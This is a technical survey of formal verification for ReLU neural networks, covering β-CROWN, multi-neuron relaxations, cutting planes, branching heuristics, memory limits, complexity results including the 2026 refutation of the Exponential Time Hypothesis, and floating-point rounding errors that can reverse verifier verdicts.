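*Fast and Complete* (2020) used this kind of bounding, with optimised slopes, within branch and bound and ran it on parallel hardware. It reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time, but its bounds did not use some of the information from each split.

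### One multiplier for each split

The tent shows what was missing. In the half where x ≥ 0, only the third ReLU is still unstable, and the backward pass gives

m ≥ 0.5 + x/2

For x ≥ 0 this is at least 0.5, which proves the property in this half. Plain bound propagation still minimises over all x from −2 to 2, so it finds −0.5 at x = −2, which the split has excluded. In this example the verifier could shorten the input range, but a split on a neuron deep inside an image classifier doesn't correspond to a simple range of pixel values.

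Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a multiplier, β ≥ 0, for each split. Since x ≥ 0 in this half, βx is never negative, and subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

m ≥ 0.5 + (1/2 − β)x

With β = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5 everywhere. For a ReLU in its inactive case, where z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. In matrix form, kD becomes kD + βS, where S has −1 for each neuron split to active, +1 for each neuron split to inactive and 0 elsewhere. This adds little work to the backward pass, and gradient ascent can tune β together with α. Wang and colleagues proved that the best α and β give exactly the bound a linear programming solver would find from the same l and u.

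The multipliers also make the method complete without a solver. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each case, and gradient ascent on β converges to the exact minimum. If the splits contradict each other, as x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ 0 do, the bound can grow without limit, and the verifier discards the case. *Fast and Complete* had to call a linear programming solver to detect such contradictions.

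Wang and colleagues tested the verifier on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, with about 3,200 to 6,800 ReLUs. They tried to verify 100 properties per network, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives mean times, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with a linear programming solver (BaBSR) | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
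| Mixed-integer programming | 2,850 s (68%) | 2,418 s (46%) | 2,302 s (40%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN, one processor core | 249 s (4%) | 178 s (4%) | 47 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, one graphics card | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Based on these mean times, β-CROWN on a graphics card was 20 to 480 times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues describe the gain as up to three orders of magnitude. The means somewhat understate the gain, because an instance that timed out counts as only one hour, however long it would have taken. However, the times for the older verifiers come from their developers, so the hardware was not the same throughout. The β-CROWN runs used an Nvidia RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory and an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X processor.

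β-CROWN's speedup came more from its method than from the graphics card. On a single processor core, it was already about 9 to 58 times faster than the solver-based method, and a graphics card made it another 2 to 8 times faster. Wang and colleagues expect the card to matter more on larger networks, since these three are small.

On Base, the solver-based verifier examined about 1,000 subproblems per property, at 2.3 seconds each. β-CROWN examined about 208,000, at 0.6 milliseconds each. Four years earlier, Bunel and colleagues had recomputed every l and u after each split. β-CROWN computes them once and afterwards updates only those of the split neurons, because on most networks the time is better spent on more subproblems. The drawback is that the bounds can be looser, so a proof may need more splits. In the tent example, if the outer ReLUs keep their original bounds, neither half reaches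 m ≥ 0, and the proof takes seven rounds of bounding instead of three.

Bounds that are quick to compute, combined with many splits, also beat a much tighter relaxation. SDP-FO, a verifier that uses semidefinite programming to capture relations between neurons, took more than 20 hours per image on an MNIST classifier and, by its developers' figures, proved robustness for 43.4% of the images. On the same classifier, β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% of 200 test images, in an average of 21 seconds each.

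### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it can combine outputs that never occur together. Constraints on several neurons at once rule out some of these combinations. Call the tent's three ReLU outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃. For every x,

- h₁ ≤ h₂ + 1, because raising a ReLU's input by 1 raises its output by at most 1
- h₃ ≤ h₂, because lowering a ReLU's input never raises its output

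Adding the two constraints gives h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ ≤ 1, which is y ≤ 1. These constraints on pairs of neurons therefore prove the exact maximum without any splits.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, a verifier that computes constraints of this kind for groups of ReLUs in the same layer. MN-BaB adds each constraint to the backward pass with its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does with splits. In tests with a perturbation radius of 1/255 on residual CIFAR-10 classifiers that were about 80% accurate, the constraints reduced the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude. The tests ran on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti.

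The saving in time was much smaller, because each bound took longer to compute. On the ResNet6-A network, the mean time per image without splitting rose from 0.4 to 13 seconds. With splitting, the constraints raised the number of images proved robust from 42 to 47 out of 100, while the mean time fell from 247 to 213 seconds. MN-BaB then chose splits better by using the multipliers to identify which neurons the constraints depended on, and by weighing each split's expected gain against the computation it required. With these changes, it proved 55 images robust in a mean time of 171 seconds, compared with 52 images in 263 seconds for β-CROWN.

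Cutting planes, or cuts, are more general. A cut is a linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without excluding any behaviour of the real network. It can link neurons in any layers, and it can include the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding, which are 1 for active ReLUs and 0 for inactive ones. Mixed-integer solvers routinely generate cuts, which helps explain why, in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), they sometimes quickly decided instances on which the best specialised verifiers timed out.

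Zhang and colleagues' GCP-CROWN combines the two approaches. A mixed-integer solver runs on the CPU with its branching switched off and only produces cuts, while the GPU does the splitting and uses the cuts in its backward passes. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to decide every instance of oval20, a benchmark built on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, averaging less than five seconds per instance. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 competition.

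On large networks, the mixed-integer solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

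a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

This cut applies in all other subproblems, including those where the verifier has not yet split either neuron. BICCOS, the method developed by Zhou and colleagues, then tries to shorten the cut. If the proof still works when only neuron 3 is inactive, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 3 as active for the rest of the search. BICCOS also searches several shallow trees before the main search to collect cuts. These cuts improved results on the competition's cifar100 and tinyimagenet networks, which were too large for cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

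*Clip-and-Verify*, from 2025, shrinks the input region using inequalities that bound propagation already produces. For the tent, the first backward pass gave m ≥ −0.5 + (2α − 1)x. Setting α = 1 rules out violations for x ≥ 0.5, and setting α = 0 rules them out for x ≤ −0.5, so the verifier can clip away both parts. On the remaining inputs, the outer ReLUs are stable, and another pass gives m ≥ 0.5, again without a split.

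With many inputs, each such inequality cuts the region along a plane. *Clip-and-Verify* uses these cuts to shrink the region and also tightens l and u throughout the network, with a procedure that runs on the graphics card and needs no external solver. This recovers some of the tightness that β-CROWN lost by no longer recomputing these bounds. Clip-and-Verify, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are now all part of α,β-CROWN.

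### Choosing which neuron to split

Choosing better neurons to split reduces the number of subproblems, even with the same bounding method. BaBSR ranks neurons by a rough estimate of how much splitting each one would improve the bounds. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the top few from that ranking, computes bounds for both halves of each candidate split, and picks the split that improves the bounds most. With β-CROWN on the Base network, FSB reduced the mean number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the mean time from 226 to 118 seconds.

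The neuron with the widest range of inputs is not necessarily the best one to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* gives an example with two neurons of equal weight, one with inputs from −2 to 18 and the other with inputs from −4 to 4. Suppose the relaxation produces a false alarm at a point where their inputs are 8 and 0. The true outputs are also 8 and 0, but the upper lines put them at 9 and 2. The narrower neuron contributes twice as much error, so the verifier should split it first. Finding the false alarm takes almost no computation, because it is the input that minimises the last linear expression of the backward pass. Inside α,β-CROWN, choosing neurons by their error at the false alarm produced smaller search trees on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks than the established rules.

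FSB looks only one split ahead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, from 2026, tries sequences of two splits, but only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice is most harmful. In Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, a trial split that stabilises p neurons in one half and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1), which favours splits that help both halves. A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8.

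The trial splits can also fix a neuron's state permanently. If a neuron's input is positive in both halves of a trial split, the neuron is active everywhere, and Marabou never needs to split it. Lookahead solved up to 57% more instances than existing branching rules in tests that covered both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Marabou's largest MNIST network had six layers of 256 neurons, or 1,536 ReLUs, which is small compared with the networks that GPU-based verifiers handle.

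None of these additions affects completeness. Cuts and clipping remove only cases that cannot contain a counterexample, and a branching rule changes only the order of the splits. β-CROWN, with or without these additions, and MN-BaB are both complete on ReLU networks because every case becomes linear after enough splits.

### Smooth functions, round regions and upper bounds

Splitting a ReLU at zero gives two linear pieces, but a smooth nonlinear function can't be split into linear pieces. GenBaB, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), chooses where to split each function and then bounds the pieces by ordinary linear bound propagation. It can also split functions of several variables, such as products. The method extends branch and bound to many architectures that ReLU splitting cannot handle.

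However, GenBaB is not complete in the strict sense. For example, the straight line joining the endpoints of z² on the interval from −1 to 1 lies up to 1 above the curve. After a split at zero, the gap in each half is at most 1/4. Each further halving divides the gap by four, but it never reaches zero. If a property holds with zero margin, the search may never end. Ferrari and colleagues therefore limit their claim of completeness to piecewise linear functions.

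*Affine-image SDP-CROWN* addresses a different weakness, which comes from the shape of the input region. Most of the results so far are for properties that let each pixel vary independently, so the region is a box. If a property limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the region is a ball. Standard bound propagation encloses this ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that is a factor of about 55.

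An earlier version of SDP-CROWN replaced boxes with ellipsoids, but only ones aligned with the coordinate axes. A layer's weights usually tilt the ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted shape in an aligned one can again make it much larger. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and optimises the bounding lines over it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this method proved robustness for 17 to 57.5 percentage points more of the images than the best earlier methods. With branch and bound, the gain was 27 to 63.5 points. The bounding method is incomplete by itself, and these figures count only proofs, so they do not show how many of the other images have counterexamples.

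All of these methods raise the lower bound on the margin. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) also lowers the upper bound, by searching for inputs with the smallest possible margin. It writes the input of each unstable ReLU as z = p − q, where p and q are not negative and at least one of them is zero, so p is exactly the ReLU's output. Apart from a tiny numerical tolerance, every solution corresponds to a real run of the network, so a solution with a negative margin is a counterexample. β-CROWN supplies the lower bounds. After each split, E-Globe starts the search from the previous solution, which makes this step up to ten times faster.

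On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, E-Globe found smaller margins than a standard attack program and ran much faster than mixed-integer programming. But it stops once the upper and lower bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other, even if zero lies between them. Li and colleagues therefore call it formally incomplete, although it settles nearly all instances in practice.

### What still runs out: memory and splits

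Intermediate bounds take a lot of memory. A verifier that bounds every neuron in a layer of 10,000 by tracing it back to an earlier layer of 30,000 may need 300 million coefficients, or 1.2 GB at four bytes each. That is for one pair of layers in one subproblem. Sparse convolutions and neurons already known to be stable can reduce this, but depth increases it, because the verifier has to trace every layer back through all the layers before it.

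The adjustable slopes add to the problem. If each intermediate bound had its own set, a network with L layers of d neurons would need on the order of L²d² slopes. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 100 million. Wang and colleagues share one set among all neurons in a layer, which loosens the bounds but reduces the number of slopes to the order of L²d, or about 100,000 in this example.

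Larger networks also leave GPU memory for fewer subproblems at a time. On a 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues processed up to 4,096 subproblems together for CIFAR-10 networks with about 6,200 ReLUs. They used batches of 10 for a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 ReLUs and batches of 8 for a residual network. β-CROWN therefore largely loses the parallelism that made it fast on the networks that need it most. The list of unfinished subproblems also takes up memory, and the algorithm stops without a result when that list reaches a set length.

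*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) measured this limit for residual CIFAR-10 networks. With 24 GB of graphics memory, α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, could handle up to nine residual blocks, each with three convolutional layers, but ran out of memory on deeper networks. For comparison, ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 16 blocks.

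The proposed remedy, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive parts and verifies them in order. For each part, it proves that the outputs stay within certain ranges, then uses those ranges as the allowed inputs of the next part. In a small example, the first part has two outputs, and a rough bound puts them within ±5 and ±10. Sample runs stay within ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tries to prove the intermediate ranges ±3 and ±5 and fails, but the attempt still yields valid ranges of ±4 and ±7, which are narrow enough to prove the property for the second part.

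Across seven networks and 140 properties, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many instances as the leading verifiers, and it handled networks as deep as ResNet36. It gets past the memory limit by giving up completeness, the guarantee of an eventual answer. It keeps a separate range for each output, which discards the relations between outputs, so it cannot prove some true properties, and it answers only "proved" or "unknown".

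The number of splits is another limit, and more memory would not remove it. On the Base network, β-CROWN averaged about 1,760 subproblems per second, or roughly six million in an hour. That is enough to cover every on/off pattern of only 22 unstable neurons, or 32 on a computer a thousand times faster. Verifiers can decide instances with hundreds of unstable neurons only because a few splits are enough to settle most cases. Wang and colleagues note that in practice a run nearly always finishes or times out long before the verifier has split every neuron.

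Early closure becomes less likely as the number of unstable neurons grows, because each split then removes a smaller part of the total error. A larger perturbation radius has the same effect, and Chiu and colleagues observe that cuts, clipping and branch and bound all tend to become less effective as the radius increases. Many images can remain undecided even at a small radius. On ResNet8-A, the deepest residual network in its tests, MN-BaB proved 23 of 100 images robust at a radius of 1/255, compared with 18 for β-CROWN. The network misclassified another 30 images or failed on them under attack. MN-BaB left the remaining 47 undecided, despite spending an average of more than six minutes per image.

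## Why is parameter count a poor guide to what can be decided?

In the 2026 competition, verifiers decided every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but not every property of a vision transformer (an image classifier built from the same kinds of layers as a language model) with only 76,000. The choice of properties explains part of this difference. Ladner and colleagues report that the transformer benchmark excludes every image for which a quick bound gives a proof or an attack program finds a counterexample, and allows 100 seconds for each remaining image. The VGG-16 benchmark perturbs randomly chosen pixels and allows an average of 20 minutes for each of its 18 properties.

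The properties also differ in how much of the network they affect. Some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change. Each ReLU in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, and 64 ReLUs share each patch, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The others keep their values from the original photograph, so a verifier can treat them as constants. But other VGG-16 properties let all 150,528 input values change, so the number of inputs that can change doesn't fully explain what can be decided either.

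### Patterns and regions

In the worst case, a verifier has to check every on/off pattern of the unstable neurons, and U unstable neurons have up to 2^U patterns. Each check is quick, because fixing the pattern leaves only a linear problem, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out. A network with ten million stable neurons and 20 unstable ones has at most 1,048,576 patterns, while a network with only 100 neurons, all unstable, has up to about 10^30.

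If the network has few inputs, most of these patterns never occur. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, so that each input is a point in a plane. Each ReLU switches on along a straight line, and the lines divide the plane into regions with one pattern each. A new line crosses k existing lines in at most k points. These cut it into at most k + 1 pieces, and each piece divides one region in two. Adding n lines one after another to an undivided plane therefore gives at most

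1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces, and the maximum is

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n ReLUs. For the tent network, with three ReLUs and one input, the formula gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is the number of patterns that actually occur.

The table applies the formula to a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, which has about 10^301 patterns regardless of the number of inputs.

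| Inputs | Most regions possible | Effect of doubling the number of ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | × 2 |
| 2 | 500,501 | × 4 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^12 | × 32 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^23 | × 1,000 |

For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of ReLUs. But for a digit classifier with 784 free inputs, the formula gives almost exactly 2^1,000 regions, so counting regions instead of patterns does not help.

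Each further layer can cut every region again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the order of n^(hd) regions for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six layers, presumably of 50 ReLUs each. One layer can then divide a region into at most 2,369,936 parts, so six layers allow at most about 2 × 10^38 regions, compared with 2 × 10^90 patterns. Both numbers are upper limits. Reluplex decided most of the ACAS Xu properties within hours or days, so it can have examined only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

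Depth can create many linear regions even with a single input. The function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. A second layer that applies the same function to the result gives two peaks, a third gives four, and 30 layers give a zigzag with about a billion linear regions. This network has only 60 ReLUs, which would give at most 61 regions if they were all in one hidden layer.

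### Changing the difficulty without changing the function

Two networks can compute the same outputs and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones.

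The tent shows how such a change can work. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the first ReLU is always active and outputs x + 1. Another way to compute x + 1 is 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which gives the network

y = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The new network gives the same output as the original for every allowed input and has only 13 parameters instead of 10, but it has three unstable neurons instead of one. The triangle relaxation gave the exact maximum, 1, for the original network but gives 1.25 for the new one, so a proof of y ≤ 1.1 now needs a split.

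Li and Nguyen developed ReluSplitter because many existing benchmark instances are too easy or too hard to show differences between modern verifiers. Their 120-instance benchmark for the 2026 competition includes original networks from four older benchmarks, among them ACAS Xu, and rewritten versions that keep the original properties. The time limit for the rewritten versions is three times as long as for the originals.

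Training can make a network easier to verify without changing its parameter count. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao et al., 2019) adds a term to the training objective that favors stable neurons, whose lower and upper bounds have the same sign. Certified training can have a similar effect, because loose bounds on unstable neurons increase the proven error. This is probably why Tjeng and colleagues needed far less time to verify the certified version of their small MNIST network than the adversarially trained version of the same size.

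### Six networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training still leaves some robustness questions undecided. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of 60,000 such questions, with 1,000 seconds for each, on six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained this way. The classifiers all use a convolutional design called CNN-7, in either a standard or a wider version.

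| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts | Timeouts as a share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 2.3% |
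| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 9.6% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters because misclassified images take no effort to decide. On TinyImageNet, the networks misclassify more than half of the images, so the plain timeout rates make these networks look easier to verify than they are.

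Widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 and raised it by 70% on TinyImageNet. At a radius of 8/255, widening didn't change the number of timeouts. Even within one design and one training method, then, a larger network isn't always harder to verify. Training for the larger radius probably left fewer neurons unstable, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

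The timeouts leave it unclear which of the two 2/255 networks is more robust. The verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of images on the standard network and 60.28% on the wide one. If every undecided image were robust, these figures would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%. The 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, because better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the guarantees in a reasonable time.

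Kaulen selected 60 of the 60,000 properties for the competition. From each network he took two that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. The competition's time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN did best and decided 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. At least 14 of these 38 must have come from the two slowest groups, since the two fastest contained only 24 properties.

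SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. Almost all the difficulty on these networks therefore seems to be in the proofs.

### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theory studies how the running time of the best possible algorithm grows on the hardest inputs as inputs get longer. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, within a fixed power of the input's length. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers assume that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

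Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The proof that Katz and colleagues published with Reluplex encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a formula whose clauses have three terms each. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark applies the same idea to 100 such formulas with known answers. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the single hidden layer has one ReLU per clause and two per variable.

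A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT formula. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Requiring ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x rules out values between 0 and 1, since the expression is positive there and zero at both ends. An input for which all of these quantities are zero satisfies the formula. A verifier that can always find such an input, or prove that there is none, therefore solves 3-SAT.

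Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, simple properties and minimal requirements on the weights. They also point out that a program can check a proposed counterexample quickly only if the numbers in it are short enough to write down. An earlier argument did not prove a limit on their length. The expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies that proof.

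These encodings need one network input for every variable in the formula. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry observe that the proof therefore doesn't show what happens when the number of inputs is fixed and only the number of neurons grows. They answer this for two kinds of network. For a network with one hidden layer, their algorithm lists the regions and solves a linear program for each output condition in each region. The important step is finding the patterns that occur without trying all 2^n, which known algorithms do in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

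The other kind is the two-level lattice network, which combines a set of linear functions by taking minimums and then maximums. Its output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. The largest networks in the competition's lattice benchmark have 64 linear functions and two inputs. Each of the 2,016 pairs of functions is equal along a line, and these lines divide the plane into at most 2,033,137 regions. The networks have up to 67 million parameters, which would rank them just below VGG-16, but many of those parameters are zeros that appear only because the benchmark stores the networks in a standard layered form.

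Ferlez and Shoukry warn that this result concerns the size of the network, not the complexity of the function. Some deep networks, like the zigzag, have exponentially many linear pieces. A lattice network with the same output could need exponentially many neurons, so it would be easy to verify relative to its size only because it was so large.

Froese and colleagues extend the polynomial result to any ReLU network with a fixed number of layers and inputs. Their algorithm lists the regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each, which takes about n^(hd) steps. That is polynomial in n, but a network with one hidden layer (h = 1) of n = 1,000 neurons and d = 5 inputs already takes about 10^15 steps. An algorithm that took 2^d × n steps would need only 32,000. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in this kind of running time, where the number of inputs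 affects a separate factor and not the power of n.

Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that verification is not one of them. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains a clique of k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. They turn the graph into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, each representing the choice of one node. To recognise connected pairs, they number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum. For example, if the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8, the red-blue pairs have sums of 5, 9, 6 and 10. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

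The clique problem is hard for a class called W[1], which most researchers believe contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. Verification inherits this hardness, and verifying networks with more layers is hard for higher classes of the same kind. If depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) study the smallest change that makes a network err, measured as the sum of the changes to all inputs. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of this change, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

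But in their experiments on small trained networks, their lower bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact values from Reluplex and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. The theorem, like Soltanalian's, is only about the worst cases.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how long the hardest cases take. Even if P ≠ NP, that time could grow much more slowly than 2^n. For more precise limits, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

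In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

multiplied by a polynomial factor. A computer-checked proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a second algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and this result too has a computer-checked proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

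The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still equal n at 65,536 variables and would fall to half of n only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77.

For verification, the effect depends on what each theorem assumed.

| Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete | None | Stands |
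| Verification takes polynomial time for a fixed number of layers and inputs | None | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation within a factor of about ln n | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | None | Stands |
| Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable | Stands under that assumption, which no longer follows from the hypothesis |
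| Listing the regions is essentially the fastest method, because the power of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs (or of layers) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
| The ln n approximation needs time exponential in some fixed power of n | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |

Soltanalian's theorem about random noise in the weights also stands, because its assumption concerns only polynomial time.

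The last two results in the table, from Froese and colleagues and from Weng and colleagues, no longer have proofs, but nobody has shown them to be false. Fortnow makes the same point about the many other lower bounds derived from the hypothesis. Listing the regions may still be close to the best possible method for the worst networks, but showing this would require a different assumption.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster verifier. The hardness proofs turn formulas into networks, so they show that a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly. Using the new algorithm for verification would require the reverse, turning a network into a formula. This is always possible for a problem in NP, but the formula may have far more variables than the original problem has choices. Fortnow gives this as the reason the new algorithm does not help with two other well-known NP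 problems, Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman.

For neural networks the increase would be severe, because the formula must reproduce all the arithmetic. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 256 logical operations, and a standard translation introduces a variable for each, so the multiplications alone need about 3.3 million variables. If the hidden constant were 1, the new algorithm would reduce the exponent from 3.3 million to about 3.2 million. Trying every one of the network's on/off patterns has an exponent of at most 300.

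Applying the new result more directly doesn't help either. Fortnow mentions Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the result also very slightly speeds up exhaustive search for any computation that guesses an answer and checks it in T steps, making the exponent a little smaller than T. But checking even one on/off pattern requires reading every weight relevant to the property, so T is at least the number of those weights, which is usually far larger than the number of unstable neurons.

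## Can the answers be trusted?

A record counts only if the verdict behind it is right. Verifiers prove statements about exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step. Most verifiers also compute their bounds in floating point. Rounding can therefore lead a method that is sound on paper to a wrong verdict, and so can a programming error.

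### How rounding reverses a verdict

In exact arithmetic, the tent network, y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), satisfies the property that y stays below 1 for every x from −2 to −0.00000001. Its largest output on that range is 0.99999999, at the right-hand end. But in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and adding 1 to −0.00000001 gives exactly 1. The network as it actually runs therefore outputs 1 and violates the property.

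The verifier's own arithmetic can fail in the same way. If we add 0.00000001 to the tent's output, y reaches 1.00000001 at x = 0, so the property y ≤ 1 is false. A verifier that uses 32-bit numbers rounds this maximum to exactly 1 and reports that the property is proved.

Those margins are tiny, but large weights can magnify the effect. Suppose a neuron adds three terms, x, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, with x between 0.6 and 1. The exact sum is x, which is always above 0.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding from left to right loses x and gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives x. Processors and graphics cards may add in different orders, so the same network can satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another.

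Ordinary networks rarely have such extreme weights. When a neuron adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error is about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of the products' absolute values. The widest neurons in VGG-16 have 25,088 inputs, so their bound is about 0.15% of that sum, and in practice most of the errors cancel. Rounding should therefore matter mainly for properties that hold or fail by a small margin, unless someone has chosen the weights or inputs to exploit it.

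In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Their counterexamples for the trained network started from synthetic images, not from the test images themselves. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports misclassified images within the certified radius of unaltered test images, which is a stronger result.

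In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Their attack exploited rounding in the verifier's mixed-integer solver. This matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, since the supplier can choose weights that produce a false certificate.

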